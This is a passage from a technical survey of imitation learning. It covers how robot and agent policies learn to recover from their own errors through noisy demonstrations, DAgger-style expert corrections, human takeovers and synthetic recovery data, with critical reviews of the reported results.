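execution error ≤ constant × (T/σ²) × training error

Execution error is the expected sum of squared differences between the learner's and the expert's states and actions over a run of T steps, with each step's contribution capped at 1. Training error is the expected sum of squared action errors on new demonstrations from the same mixture.

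The theorem assumes that the expert's closed loop is incrementally stable, so the effects of a disturbance die away. It also assumes limits on the curvature of the dynamics, the expert's policy and the learned policy, and on how steeply both policies respond to the state. The noise must be small enough for the linear description to hold. The maximum noise level depends on the machine and the policies but not on the training error, so σ can stay fixed as more data makes the policy more accurate.

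The factor T/σ² comes from a cautious estimate of how often the learner makes a large error. If its squared action error is well below order σ², the learner stays close enough to the path for the expert's kind of correction to work. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the squared error exceeds some multiple of σ² is at most the average squared error divided by that multiple. The proof adds these probabilities over the run and assumes that each large error could spoil up to T steps.

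When very large errors are rare, the result improves. The main term is then a constant times the training error on clean demonstrations, and T/σ⁴ multiplies only the square of the training error on the mixture. With enough data, the length of the task almost stops mattering. This suggests that a training set needs enough noisy data to teach stability, after which further improvement can come mostly from clean data.

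### Why clean demonstrations still matter

A dataset of only noisy demonstrations can leave out the path the expert follows without noise. Zhang and colleagues show this with x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), where the state x and action u have many components and the expert uses u = −x. Without noise, the expert reaches zero in one step and stays there. With noise, each action cancels the previous deviation but adds a new one, so every later state is the newly added noise, σz, rather than zero.

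In many dimensions, random vectors rarely fall near zero. If a vector is drawn uniformly from a ball centered at zero, the chance that it lies within half the radius of the center is 1 in 2 in one dimension, 1 in 64 in six, and about 1 in 131,000 in 17. A learner can therefore match the expert on every noisy example and still give a wrong action at zero, where the undisturbed machine should rest.

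The curvature limit, C, restricts how much a policy can change inside that gap. The hidden action error can still be of order Cσ², and the squared execution error of order C²σ⁴. Collecting more noisy demonstrations is unlikely to remove this error, but a single clean run reveals it because it passes through zero. Halving the noise would cut the squared error to a sixteenth, but would also make the recovery examples less informative.

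The mixture gives a much stronger guarantee than noisy demonstrations alone. With only noisy demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues derive a bound on the execution error with one term proportional to the training error divided by σ² and another proportional to σ². Choosing σ to balance the terms makes the bound proportional to the square root of the training error. Ignoring constants, a training error of one in a million then gives a bound of one in a thousand. With the mixture, the second term disappears and the bound is of order one in a million.

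The exact mix of clean and noisy runs appears to matter less in practice. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of clean runs on HalfCheetah from none to all. Including both kinds helped, but the proportions made little difference once there were enough noisy runs.

### Comparisons with DAgger and DART

Zhang and colleagues also compared training on fixed-noise data, all collected before training, with DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Each demonstration lasted up to 300 steps, and half of the runs in the fixed-noise data had no added noise. All methods used the same number of demonstrations, but DAgger and DART collected theirs in five rounds and trained a new policy after each.

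Sufficiently strong fixed noise performed about as well as DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah and was more reliable than either on Humanoid. Zhang and colleagues attribute DAgger's weaker results to poor runs by partly trained policies, and DART's to the way it shaped the noise. Larger noise generally improved the results as long as the expert could tolerate it. At the highest noise level on Humanoid, falls cut the expert's runs short, which lost about a fifth of the possible data.

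These results weaken the case for fitting the noise in every direction, but they are less decisive about DAgger. In the 2017 tests, DAgger also did worse on Humanoid when it retrained only occasionally, and five rounds is a sparse schedule. The good results for fixed noise don't contradict its failure in 2017 either. The untuned noise in those tests had a typical total size of about 4 across the humanoid's 17 motor commands, whereas the largest noise Zhang and colleagues used was 0.25. If the two versions of the simulator scaled commands the same way, the earlier noise was about 16 times as strong.

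*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used noisy demonstrations to train a simulated robot arm to attach a leg to a table. Moderate noise, combined with a suitable share of noise-free demonstrations, raised the success rate for some lengths of action chunk, but a poorly chosen noise level or share lowered it.

Zeng and colleagues' scripted expert imitated human habits such as pausing and following a hidden plan, so its action did not depend only on the current state. Noise makes such an expert harder to copy. It can push the arm back to a position it has already passed while the expert continues with the next stage, so the expert takes different actions in similar states. Velocity normally helps a policy infer the expert's intention, but here it also reflected the added noise, so they had to remove it from the policy's inputs.

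Both groups point out a further difficulty with action chunks. Later actions in a recorded chunk respond to random pushes that happened after the chunk began. The policy has no information about those pushes when it predicts the chunk, so useful corrections look like random variation in the labels. The effect grows with chunk length.

### Whether the expert has to be consulted again

Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation does not require repeated, adaptive queries to the expert. Their theorem supports this when the task is smooth and stable, the policy can fit the expert closely, and the noise level is suitable. They leave open how much repeated interaction would help in practice.

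Finding the right noise level may require repeated trials. Zhang and colleagues tried five levels on HalfCheetah and three on Humanoid. This is easy when the expert is a program, but a human expert would have to provide new demonstrations for each level. DART needs fewer trials, but *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* points out that DART's estimate of the final error may also need tuning.

Contact is difficult because the effect of an action can change abruptly. A gripper two millimetres too high may pass over a part that it would push at the right height, and a linear model of one case is little use for predicting the other. The simulated runners also touch the ground, so noise can work even where the theorem's assumptions don't hold. But MuJoCo softens such contacts, and a foot landing slightly early is usually easier to correct than a dropped part.

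Delicate tasks can tolerate only a little noise. Zhang and colleagues warn that equal noise in every direction may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots. Zeng and colleagues added less noise in states that needed more precision. Their noise had a maximum standard deviation of 5 millimetres, for commands that typically moved the arm 25 millimetres. Adjusting the noise this way requires knowing in advance where precision matters.

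Some experts are not smooth, such as MPC at its limits and fuel-saving spacecraft controllers. Where their action changes abruptly, noisy examples can show the learner both actions but not a single slope to copy. Zhang and colleagues expect their results to extend to piecewise smooth policies, but their current theorem does not cover them.

The theorem also leaves out external disturbances. A drone's motor noise may rarely produce the same motion as a sideways gust, so the argument that noise covers the directions of policy errors does not apply to wind. Even where the directions agree, random noise seldom drives the state to its extremes. With uniform action noise between −0.01 and 0.01, the scalar system's states stay within the same ±0.02 tube as under gusts of that size. But the edge of the tube is three standard deviations from the centre, so the recording contains few examples there.

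Adding small amounts of noise to a successful run also doesn't reproduce many of the learner's larger mistakes. For example, a robot might close its gripper beside a cup and carry on without the cup. A competent expert may never demonstrate that situation, even with slightly noisy commands.

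## Collecting corrections in states the learner reaches

A partly trained policy that is left to run will soon make the mistakes that a competent expert never demonstrates, such as closing the gripper beside a cup. DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, uses the learner's own runs to find such states and the expert to label them:

1. Collect demonstrations from the expert and train a policy on them.
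2. Run the policy. In every state it reaches, record the action that the expert would take there, but let the machine carry out the policy's own action.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for N rounds, then keep whichever policy does best in validation.

In the scalar system, undisturbed demonstrations leave the gain undetermined. Suppose the first policy has a gain of zero and a gust moves the machine to 0.01. Twenty steps later the deviation has grown to 0.38, and the expert has labelled every state along the way, from −0.007 at the start to −0.27 at the end. These labels all lie on the line u = −0.7x, so fitting them gives the next policy the right gain.

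Without the gust, the machine would have stayed at zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the round. DAgger therefore prepares a policy for its own errors, but it prepares the policy for gusts and pushes only if they occur during the collection runs.

Ross and colleagues also let the expert take a random share of the steps in early rounds, so that a poor first policy spends less time in states that a better one would never visit. They found that giving the learner full control after the first round often worked best in practice.

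### The guarantee and the recoverability constant

Let ε_N be the average error, over the states from all N rounds, of the single policy that fits the expert best there. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds at least one of the N policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + constant

where T is again the horizon and u, the recoverability constant, is the most that a single mistake can cost once the expert takes over.

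The proof uses online learning, the study of prediction on data that arrives in sequence. Each round tests the current policy on data it has not trained on, which are the expert's actions in the states that this policy visits. For a suitable loss, a learner that retrains on all past data every round has an average error over the rounds close to ε_N, and the gap shrinks roughly as 1/N. At least one policy must do no worse than this average, so it has a low error in the states it visits, which the smaller bound in the section on error growth requires.

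With T = 100, u = 5 and an error of one in a thousand, the term uTε_N is 0.5, while the quadratic bound for behaviour cloning allows an extra cost of 10.

The size of u depends on the task and the expert. In the scalar system, let the cost of a step be the size of the deviation. One action that is wrong by e leaves a deviation of e, which the expert halves at every step. The total cost of the mistake is e + e/2 + e/4 + …, which never exceeds 2e however long the task lasts. But an irreversible mistake, such as dropping a glass, can make u as large as T, and DAgger's bound is then no better than behaviour cloning's. Labels collected after the glass breaks are useless, so the policy has to learn from the states just before it breaks.

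The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which a neural network's loss generally is not. It also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT, even with unlimited runs in each round, and needs on the order of u²T² rounds if each has only a few runs. Even if u is only 1, a drone with a horizon of 3,000 would need thousands of rounds in the first case and millions in the second, whereas the comparisons on simulated runners in the previous section used five.

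The error ε_N can also be larger than the error on clean demonstrations, because one network has to match the expert in all the unusual states that the early policies reached. If the bound counts any inexact action as a mistake, it is as uninformative for continuous commands as the quadratic bound. If the loss instead measures the size of the action error, a weaker guarantee still holds, namely that the total action error over a run is at most Tε_N plus a constant. Whether the machine stays near its path despite small action errors then depends on its stability.

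### Half-trained policies and disconnected pilots

DAgger lets a partly trained policy control the machine. In the scalar system, a policy with a gain of zero turns the 0.01 gust into a deviation of nearly 15 within 40 steps. In a simulator, this wastes only computing time, but a real drone would crash into a wall.

A planner can compute the right action for any state, but a person finds this harder because people steer partly by watching how the machine responds to them, and they lose this feedback when the learner's commands move it. Suppose a pilot holding a disconnected stick answers every deviation x with −2.5x. If these commands reached the scalar system, the deviation would switch sides and grow by 30% at each step. A pilot in control would notice within a few steps and ease off. The disconnected pilot sees only the learner's motion and keeps recording labels that would destabilise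 the machine.

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), published in 2019, addresses both problems by having an operator watch the learner run and take over when it gets into a bad state. The operator's commands then move the machine, so the labels come from ordinary driving, and a timely takeover prevents a crash. Hu and colleagues describe later variants that also train on selected parts of the learner's own runs or improve the controls that operators use.

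DAgger's proof applies less directly to data from takeovers. The operator labels nothing until the situation looks bad, so the data can miss earlier states in which a small correction would have been enough. After the takeover, the states visited depend on the operator's driving rather than the learner's.

### Going back before going forward

Operators who take over tend to continue the task from wherever the robot is. In a simulated assembly task, Hu and colleagues counted about three frames of forward correction for every frame of recovery in ordinary takeover data, and about ten in later rounds. Their method, RaC, requires operators to bring the robot back to a familiar state before completing the current part of the task. The run then ends, even if later parts remain.

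Stopping keeps the robot from entering the next part of the task from a state that the operator arranged. The learner might never reach such a state by itself, so Hu and colleagues prefer to spend the operators' time on the parts where it currently fails. In the simulated task, stopping early improved the results even when operators did not follow the recovery rule.

The robot had two seven-jointed arms and three cameras. Operators held virtual-reality controllers and pressed a side button to take over, without first lining up their hands with the robot's. To show the operators what counted as familiar, a program overlaid the camera picture with a heat map of where the grippers had spent time in the original demonstrations.

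Hu and colleagues began with one batch of complete demonstrations. In each later round, operators intervened while the current policy ran, and the researchers then retrained the policy on everything collected so far. They kept only the human-controlled part of each interrupted run. They also kept whole runs in which the policy succeeded unaided, which required no operator effort.

The three real tasks were hanging a shirt, sealing a container with a snap-on lid and packing a burger into a takeaway box. They took six, ten and nine rounds. Each task has several parts that depend on one another, and this makes retrying valuable. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a part succeeds, and r the chance that the robot gets back to a usable state after a failed attempt. With no limit on attempts, it completes the part with probability

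p / (1 − (1 − p)r)

If each attempt at a part succeeds with probability 0.8 and the robot never recovers from a failure, it completes a five-part task 33% of the time. If it recovers from 90% of failures and tries again each time, each part succeeds with probability 0.976 and the whole task 88% of the time. This assumes that attempts are independent, which is false if the robot tends to repeat the same mistake. Recovery is also often easier to learn than the task. When hanging a shirt, for example, the robot can try again from many positions of the shirt and hanger, but it has to put the collar over the hanger in one particular way.

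The measured behaviour fits this account. Policies from later rounds made more recoveries per successful run, and success rates rose roughly alongside them. Their successful runs in simulation also lasted longer than those of policies trained on complete demonstrations or on HG-DAgger data. But the link between recoveries and success is a correlation across training rounds, and later policies were also trained on more data of every kind.

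Hu and colleagues tested each real-robot policy 60 times, so the 78.3% success rate at shirt hanging corresponds to 47 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 87%. Five hours of mixed data therefore reached a success rate similar to the earlier project's 75%, but the result does not show that they beat it. The earlier project's 89 hours is an estimate based on 5,345 demonstrations at an assumed one minute each. Another project used 116 hours of demonstrations together with vision-language data. Hu and colleagues estimated its success rate at about 64% by measuring the bars in a published diagram.

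The comparison on the same robot is more reliable. With equal amounts of human data on shirt hanging, ordinary takeovers beat additional complete demonstrations, and RaC beat both. Hu and colleagues tested additional complete demonstrations on only one of the three real tasks because collecting them for all three would have required too many resources.

### Takeovers in large robot models

Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that turn camera pictures and a written instruction into robot motions. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence trains one on demonstrations, its own attempts and HG-DAgger-style takeovers. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. An action is marked as good if it lowers this prediction enough, and human corrections are always marked as good. The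 policy learns from both good and bad actions, together with their marks. In use, the robot runs the policy with the mark set to "good".

Amin and colleagues are frank about the limits of the corrections. They report that taking over disrupts a run, that even expert operators cannot keep a consistent quality, and that corrections do not improve subtler qualities such as speed. In their view, corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions that it would not find by itself. (Marking every correction as good sits awkwardly with the uneven quality.)

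Each of two training rounds on cardboard box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers. The number of boxes finished per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. The robot then succeeded about 90% of the time at both folding and labelling a box within ten minutes.

No test removed the takeovers from the box data, so their share of the gain is unknown. On folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 unaided attempts raised output by 50%. In another test, the robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing the wrong way, and two rounds of 600 unaided attempts brought its success rate to 97%. Learning from outcomes can evidently remove a frequent mistake if the robot sometimes avoids it by chance. Takeovers should matter more for failures the robot never escapes on its own, but these experiments do not test that.

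Language-model agents drift in a similar way. A software agent that searches for a bug in the wrong file builds up a history that its expert would not have produced. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let a student model work on a bug for a random number of turns, up to 30, before a stronger model took over and finished. They kept only runs whose final code passed the tests, and trained the student on the stronger model's part. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a student with 32 billion parameters improved from 31.2% to 40.0% after training on 961 such runs and 2,000 complete expert runs. Training on 3,000 complete expert runs instead raised it to 36.0%. When training on the mixed runs also included the student's part, it reached 31.8%. The method has no guarantee like DAgger's. *Recovering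 Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes a related procedure for agents that operate graphical interfaces. It returns to a suspected mistake in a failed run and lets an agent continue from there with written advice.

### Staging failures for people to fix

Waiting for a robot to fail and then resetting it takes time, so Ge and colleagues arranged the failures themselves. Operators driving the robot collected 49 usable recoveries per hour, including the time for set-up, resets and discarded attempts. People using their own hands and filming from their own viewpoint collected about 517 per hour.

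As the opening section described, human recoveries did little for the robot when there were no robot recoveries. EgoRecovery, Ge and colleagues' method for combining the two, takes only four numbers from each stretch of human recovery, which describe the size of the remaining correction and how it unfolds over the next moments, but not its direction. A shared part of the network learns to predict these numbers from both human and robot recordings, and the network learns direction, contact and motor commands from the robot's own recoveries. Another output estimates whether the robot needs to recover and suppresses the four numbers when it does not.

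After training on 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries and 300 human recoveries, the robot succeeded from 68 of 80 failure starts (85%). A network trained on the same data without this mechanism succeeded from 57 of the 80. When the recovery signal was always on, success from normal starts dropped from 80% to 70%, so recovery training can harm ordinary performance if the policy cannot detect when recovery is needed.

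Collecting 300 human recoveries takes about as long as collecting 30 robot recoveries. Ge and colleagues therefore compared their mixture with 80 robot recoveries and no human ones, which gave 60%. Shifting the mixture further toward human recoveries did not help, as 600 human recoveries with only 20 robot ones gave 75%. A moderate number of robot recoveries is still needed, presumably because human hands cannot show how a gripper should make contact.

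Hu and colleagues object to staged failures in principle, because a person's idea of a failure may not match the mistakes a particular policy makes. The results of Ge and colleagues do not settle this, since they trained and tested on the same families of staged failures.

### Letting a learned model do the correcting

*ReGuide* (Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the person with a learned model that predicts where a chunk of actions will take the robot. While the diffusion policy generates a chunk, these predictions steer it towards states typical of the current stage of the task.

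The push applies only when the predicted state is somewhat unusual, because it could spoil a correct action near the demonstrations, and the model's predictions are unreliable far from them. In tests on one task, removing the upper limit on how unusual the state can be reduced the gain over an unguided policy from 4.4 percentage points to 1.4. Lin and colleagues then add the successful guided runs to the training data and train the policy again.

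They tested four simulated robot-arm tasks, using only 10 to 80 demonstrations for each so that the starting policies would be weak.

| Task | Starting policy | With guidance | Best result after training on guided runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 49.2% | 50.1% | 72.3% |
| Square | 56.3% | 58.4% | 73.4% |
| Transport | 46.6% | 51.4% | 70.6% |
| Tool Hang | 3.1% | 3.8% | 24.0% |

Guidance by itself hardly helped, so the improvement came from training on the guided runs. Because there were so few demonstrations, adding successful runs of any kind would have produced some of that improvement. But in comparisons on three of the tasks, training on guided runs helped more than training on the same number of unguided ones.

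Keeping only successes limits what the policy can learn. If the guided robot never recovers from a certain kind of failure, no example of that failure enters the data. This may be one reason Tool Hang stayed at 24%, although that task also started from a very weak policy.

*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RECON, which addresses a different shortage of data. Its policy trains mostly inside a world model, a network that learns to predict what the machine will do. To avoid exploiting the model's errors, the policy stays away from states where the predictions are uncertain. Its real runs then collect little data from those states, so the model remains inaccurate in the states where a push might take the machine.

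Chen and colleagues add a second policy, the explorer, which acts for 150 of the 500 steps in a full episode. It trains inside the world model with the reward

D + βUG

where D measures how closely the behaviour resembles the expert's, U is the disagreement between several versions of the world model, and β sets the weight of exploration. G is an estimate of recoverability between 0 and 1. To compute it, the world model imagines five steps of the main policy from the state where the explorer's imagined run ends, and checks whether the behaviour looks like the expert's again. A state from which the main policy cannot return earns almost no bonus, however uncertain it is.

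The expert labels nothing during this process. The explorer's data improves the world model, and the main policy learns to recover by practising in that model. Only the main policy runs in the tests.

Chen and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL, the method it extends, on eight simulated tasks with disturbances absent from training, including action noise, delays, sudden impulses and changed dynamics. RECON did better in 19 of 24 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in four. On a maze task with action noise, RECON's success rate was 99%, compared with 42% for CMIL. On a drawer-opening task, RECON's success rate fell to 92.6% under impulses or changed dynamics, while CMIL's stayed at 100%.

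Individual figures may be unreliable because each is an average over only three training runs. For example, RECON closed a tap 70% of the time without disturbance and 85% with a delay, though a delay is unlikely to make the task easier. The number of wins is therefore more convincing than the size of any single win.

Dropping G from the explorer's reward made later performance worse, most clearly on the maze and on a simulated walker, so uncertainty alone does not select useful data well. Predicted recoverability also correlated strongly with whether the policy returned to the expert's region. But G comes from the same world model that the explorer is supposed to improve, so the estimate is likely to be least accurate in the uncertain states that the explorer seeks out. A wrong estimate wastes a few steps in a simulator but could make a real walking robot fall.

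## Making recovery examples from existing data and simulators

Engineers often have recorded demonstrations but nobody to label new states. A program can then make recovery examples by displacing a recorded state and computing an action that leads back to the demonstration. Displacing the state is easy, but the computed action may be wrong, and a network trained on it will learn the error.

Suppose the program takes a recording of a robot arm holding a cup and shifts the arm's position by five centimetres. If the cup's position stays the same, the arm and cup are now in positions they could never occupy together. A cupboard door may also block the arm's assumed path back. Even if the path is clear, the right motor command depends on the cup's weight, which the program may not have.

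### Extra cameras and redrawn roads

ALVINN's shifted views were all synthetic, but Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, recorded some of theirs with real cameras. Their NVIDIA car had three cameras behind the windscreen, and the left and right ones captured what the middle one would have seen from an off-centre car, without distortion from warping. For other shifts, and for rotations, a program warped the nearest camera's picture as if everything below the horizon were flat ground and everything above it were infinitely far away. This distorts cars, poles and trees, but they report that the distortions did not cause big problems in training. They labelled each displaced view with the steering that would return the car to the right position and heading in two seconds.

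A policy can correct an offset only if the offset is visible in the image. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes an early trial in which a network had to identify which of three cameras had taken an image.

The trained network steered about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns. Bojarski and colleagues did not compare it with a network trained without displaced views, so the figure does not show how much those views contributed. Their simulator could not reveal much harm from the distortions, because it warped its test pictures in the same way.

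The network in *ChauffeurNet* (2018) drives from a computer-drawn map of the road and the surrounding traffic, which a program can redraw exactly for a displaced car. The program moves the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre along each axis and turns the car there by up to 60 degrees. It then fits a smooth curve from the original start through the new point to the original end. A filter removes curves that are too tight to be practical. Each perturbed example counts a tenth as much as a real one in training, to keep the network from learning to swerve.

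Some of the new curves run into other vehicles or off the road. The designers deliberately kept these wrong labels and added separate penalties for predicted collisions and for leaving the road. The real recordings contained no collisions, so without the perturbed paths the collision penalty would have had little effect after the early rounds of training.

In 20 simulated approaches to a bend, the car started off-centre and at an angle to the lane. A network trained without perturbed paths never recovered. All the networks trained with perturbed paths recovered in the half of the tests with lower starting speeds. Only two also recovered at higher speeds, and both gave the penalties more weight relative to imitation, so perturbed paths alone were not enough at those speeds.

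*Judge, Then Drive* (2026) uses a similar technique for a different purpose. It generates 10.9 million deliberately poor trajectories from about 1.06 million recorded frames and trains a driving model to improve them. A simple vehicle model tracks the lane-shifted trajectories so that a real car could follow them.

### Corrections from a learned model

For a drone or a walking robot, the correction depends on how the machine responds to its motors as well as on geometry. *CCIL* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) learns this response from the demonstrations by training a network f̂ to predict the change in state at each step. The training penalises the network if a small difference in the state alters the prediction by more than a set multiple of that difference. This keeps the predictions from changing sharply just outside the data.

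CCIL then works backwards from a state that the expert reached. Take a recorded step in which action a led from state s to state s′. The program adds a small random amount Δ to the action and solves for the state z from which the altered action would still lead to s′:

z + f̂(z, a + Δ) = s′

The pair (z, a + Δ) is a recovery example. A second version keeps the expert's action and looks for a different state from which it leads to s. For this version, Ke and colleagues prove that the model's error at z is at most

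ε + (K₁ + K₂)‖z − s‖

where ε is its error on the recorded step, and K₁ and K₂ limit how fast the real and learned dynamics vary with the state. Since the bound grows with distance, they discard labels for states beyond a chosen distance. *Data Efficient Behavior Cloning for Fine Manipulation via Continuity-based Corrective Labels* (2024) applies the method to delicate tasks and likewise sets the size of the trusted neighbourhood by hand.

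CCIL lets its dynamics model change abruptly where contact makes the dynamics discontinuous, if the data require it, and generates no labels in those regions. It still outperformed plain behavior cloning on a simulated pendulum that bounced back at certain angles, but by a smaller margin than on an ordinary pendulum.

The bound is useful only if it is small compared with the displacement. On the ordinary pendulum, the labels missed the expert's state by 0.024 on average, well below a calculated bound of about 0.066. But that bound is calculated for a displacement of 0.005, so the average miss was nearly five times the displacement, unless most displaced states were farther out.

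In the scalar system, a model can fit every recording and still produce bad corrections. Suppose the recordings start off the path, so they contain states x with actions −0.7x and next states 0.5x. A model x(t+1) = ax + bu fits them all exactly whenever a − 0.7b = 0.5. The true values, a = 1.2 and b = 1, satisfy this equation, but so do a = 0.675 and b = 0.25, because the expert never varies the action independently of the state.

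For the rest point, CCIL's labels lie on the line u = −(a/b)x. The true values of a and b give a gain of 1.2, which returns the system to zero in one step. The other values give a gain of 2.7, which makes the real deviation switch sides and grow by half at every step. In this small example, the bad labels would conflict with the recorded pairs. With many state variables, displaced states can lie in directions where no recordings conflict with the bad labels. Simchowitz and colleagues' impossibility results also rest on the fact that demonstrations may not identify the dynamics.

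Ke and colleagues tested CCIL on 14 simulated tasks and report that it did best on 10. On the eight walking and manipulation tasks, with noise in the sensors and motors, CCIL always had a higher average score than plain cloning, although several differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. A simpler baseline that added noise to the training data did better than CCIL on three of the eight.

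CCIL did less well in a later paper, *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, 2026), which tested it on 51 simulated robot-arm tasks. It succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for plain cloning. Both policies chose one action at a time. On the same tasks, policies that predicted chunks of 20 actions succeeded about half the time without any recovery data, so the choice of policy mattered far more than CCIL's labels.

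### Leaving the first actions free

Park and Lee avoid having to calculate a correction. Their method, PARS (Perturbation-Augmented Recovery Supervision), is for policies that predict action chunks. It adds a random error ε to the robot's sensed joint positions and gripper state, and leaves the rest of the observation o as recorded. The policy π predicts 20 actions from the altered observation. Training ignores the first ten and compares only the last ten with the demonstration:

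loss = gap(π(o), a₁…a₂₀) + λ · gap(last ten of π(o + ε), a₁₁…a₂₀)

The first term is ordinary behaviour cloning on the unaltered observation, and λ sets the weight of the second.

Each action is a small change in the joint angles, but the second term compares joint positions, which are the starting position plus all the changes so far. If the arm appears to start 0.1 radians off, the first eleven changes must together remove that error for the eleventh position to be right. The policy can spread the correction over those steps in different ways.

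Ordinary noise augmentation also alters the sensed position but keeps all 20 original targets. If those targets are changes in angle, the arm follows them and stays 0.1 radians off the path. If they are positions, the arm must return to the path in one 0.05-second step, which takes an extra 2 radians per second. The planner that produced the demonstrations was limited to 1 radian per second. With PARS, the correction can take 0.55 seconds and needs about 0.2 radians per second. In the experiments, noise augmentation produced more fast and jerky motion than PARS with most types of policy.

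Diffusion policies and the related flow-matching policies need a complete sequence as their training target. Park and Lee use the current policy to generate one from the altered observation, adjust it until its later part matches the demonstration, and train on the result. The first ten labels therefore come partly from the policy. Because a poorly trained policy produces poor labels, they wait 15,000 or 20,000 training steps before using these labels with the diffusion policy.

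The 51 tasks come from RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation problems such as closing a box or putting an umbrella in a stand. For each task, Park and Lee trained separate policies on 100 demonstrations and ran each policy 50 times. The robot carried out all 20 actions before taking a new observation.

| Policy | Demonstrations only | With noise augmentation | With PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 58.0% | 60.0% | 66.9% |
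| Streaming flow | 49.8% | 46.7% | 61.6% |
| Transformer | 57.4% | 59.3% | 67.7% |
| ACT (a transformer that also models variation between demonstrations) | 58.8% | 60.0% | 68.2% |
| Diffusion | 47.6% | 46.2% | 56.0% |
| Diffusion, choosing among several candidate chunks | 53.5% | 56.7% | 60.2% |

The gain over demonstrations alone probably overstates the benefit, because Park and Lee searched for the best perturbation settings on each task and report the best result. If they used the same runs to choose and score the settings, picking the best of three equally good settings would add about six percentage points by luck, assuming 50 runs and a true success rate of 60%. Noise augmentation is the fairer comparison because its settings were also chosen for each task. PARS beat it by 3.5 to 14.9 points.

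The averages also don't show large losses on some tasks. On a task of pushing several buttons, the transformer's success rate fell from 90% to 44% and ACT's fell from 100% to 68%. The transformer's success rate at lifting a toilet seat rose from 38% to 90%.

To check whether the policies had learned to recover, Park and Lee collected states in which ordinary policies had strayed far from the demonstrations. From these states, the first four types of policy in the table predicted motions that ended closer to demonstrated joint positions than they began. The motions predicted by the two diffusion policies still led away from those positions, but less than before. This is evidence of learned recovery from real policy errors, though the tests covered only predicted motion and included no pushes.

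PARS reduces the risk of wrong labels mainly by keeping the perturbations small and not prescribing how the arm returns. Park and Lee also derive conditions under which the free part of the motion stays within speed and acceleration limits. At 20 steps per second and an acceleration limit of 4 radians per second squared, the conditions allow the predicted positions to shift by at most 0.0025 radians. The perturbations were typically several hundredths, so if these are in radians, an arm that returned gradually would exceed the allowed shift. The conditions also do not rule out collisions.

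The altered observations may also be physically impossible. If the arm is holding a cup, changing only the joint reading moves the arm away from the cup in the data, and a camera image would still show the arm in its old position. The experiments used numerical states, not images, and Park and Lee leave cameras and physical robots to future work.

The PARS paper concludes that a policy can learn some recovery from existing demonstrations, without new robot runs or expert labels during training. The results support this for small displacements of the arm. The paper does not compare PARS with DAgger or with human takeovers, so it is still unclear how much online interaction would add. Training on slightly altered joint readings also cannot teach a robot what to do after it has dropped something.

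### Checking the return in a simulator

A physics simulator can prevent impossible observations by moving the arm and everything it touches together. Ma, Auddy and Toussaint, in *Velocity Field Based Data Augmentation for Corrective Imitation Learning*, place a simulated arm off its demonstrated path and steer it with the velocity

−α∇d(x) + v(t)

where d(x) is the distance from the path, v(t) is the demonstrated velocity, and α sets how strongly the arm heads back. The simulator carries out the motion, so any pictures it records match the arm's real position.

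They tested this on lifting a cube that jumped to a new place during the attempt. When it jumped late, a diffusion policy trained on 200 demonstrations succeeded 30% of the time. Adding 500 corrective motions raised this to 60%, but training on 700 ordinary demonstrations from random starting positions gave 90%. For a simpler network, the two kinds of data worked about equally well. On an easy task, varied starting positions may therefore make corrective motions unnecessary.

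A return path is harder to guess when the robot is in contact with an object. In *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) work with a two-armed robot that turns a cardboard box or passes a bar. One of the turns takes under half a second, so a hand that touches the box slightly late can miss it. Their method, PGDG, starts from one human demonstration and adapts it to different object positions. It then varies the planned actions at random, runs every variation to the end in a simulator, and keeps only the successful runs.

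Among these runs, PGDG favours those that stray noticeably but not too far, drops near-duplicates, and samples more variations around the ones it keeps. Without the duplicate check, larger datasets did not reliably give better policies.

A successful run can still contain bad actions, such as the one that first moved the robot off course. PGDG therefore picks the states farthest from the demonstration and searches for a better short sequence of actions from each. It scores each candidate sequence by simulating the rest of the task and penalizing failure. This is a stronger test than checking whether the hand gets back to its old path, because the box might have slipped in the meantime.

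In simulation, success rates on the four tasks ranged from 38% to 70% with repositioned demonstrations and from 78% to 97% with PGDG. On the real robot, success at the fast turn rose from 35% to 82%. The most common failure there was slipping. Real cardboard gives way under the hands, whereas the simulated box was rigid and had more grip, so some actions that passed the simulator's test were wrong for the real box. Dai and colleagues say that PGDG finds variations of the original strategy but is not designed to find new strategies.

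A simulated expert can also plan a correction directly. *ARSTAG* (Li, Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses language-model agents to build a simulated scene from one photograph and a written instruction, and to write a program that performs the task. The program has access to the exact position of every object. During a demonstration, the simulator displaces the arm as it approaches an object or makes it close its gripper in the wrong place, and sometimes moves the object as well. The program then plans again from the new state.

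Li and colleagues exclude the disturbance itself from the training data and keep what follows only if it completes the task. A policy therefore learns to retry after a missed grasp without learning to miss. Slightly noisy demonstrations tend not to include missed grasps.

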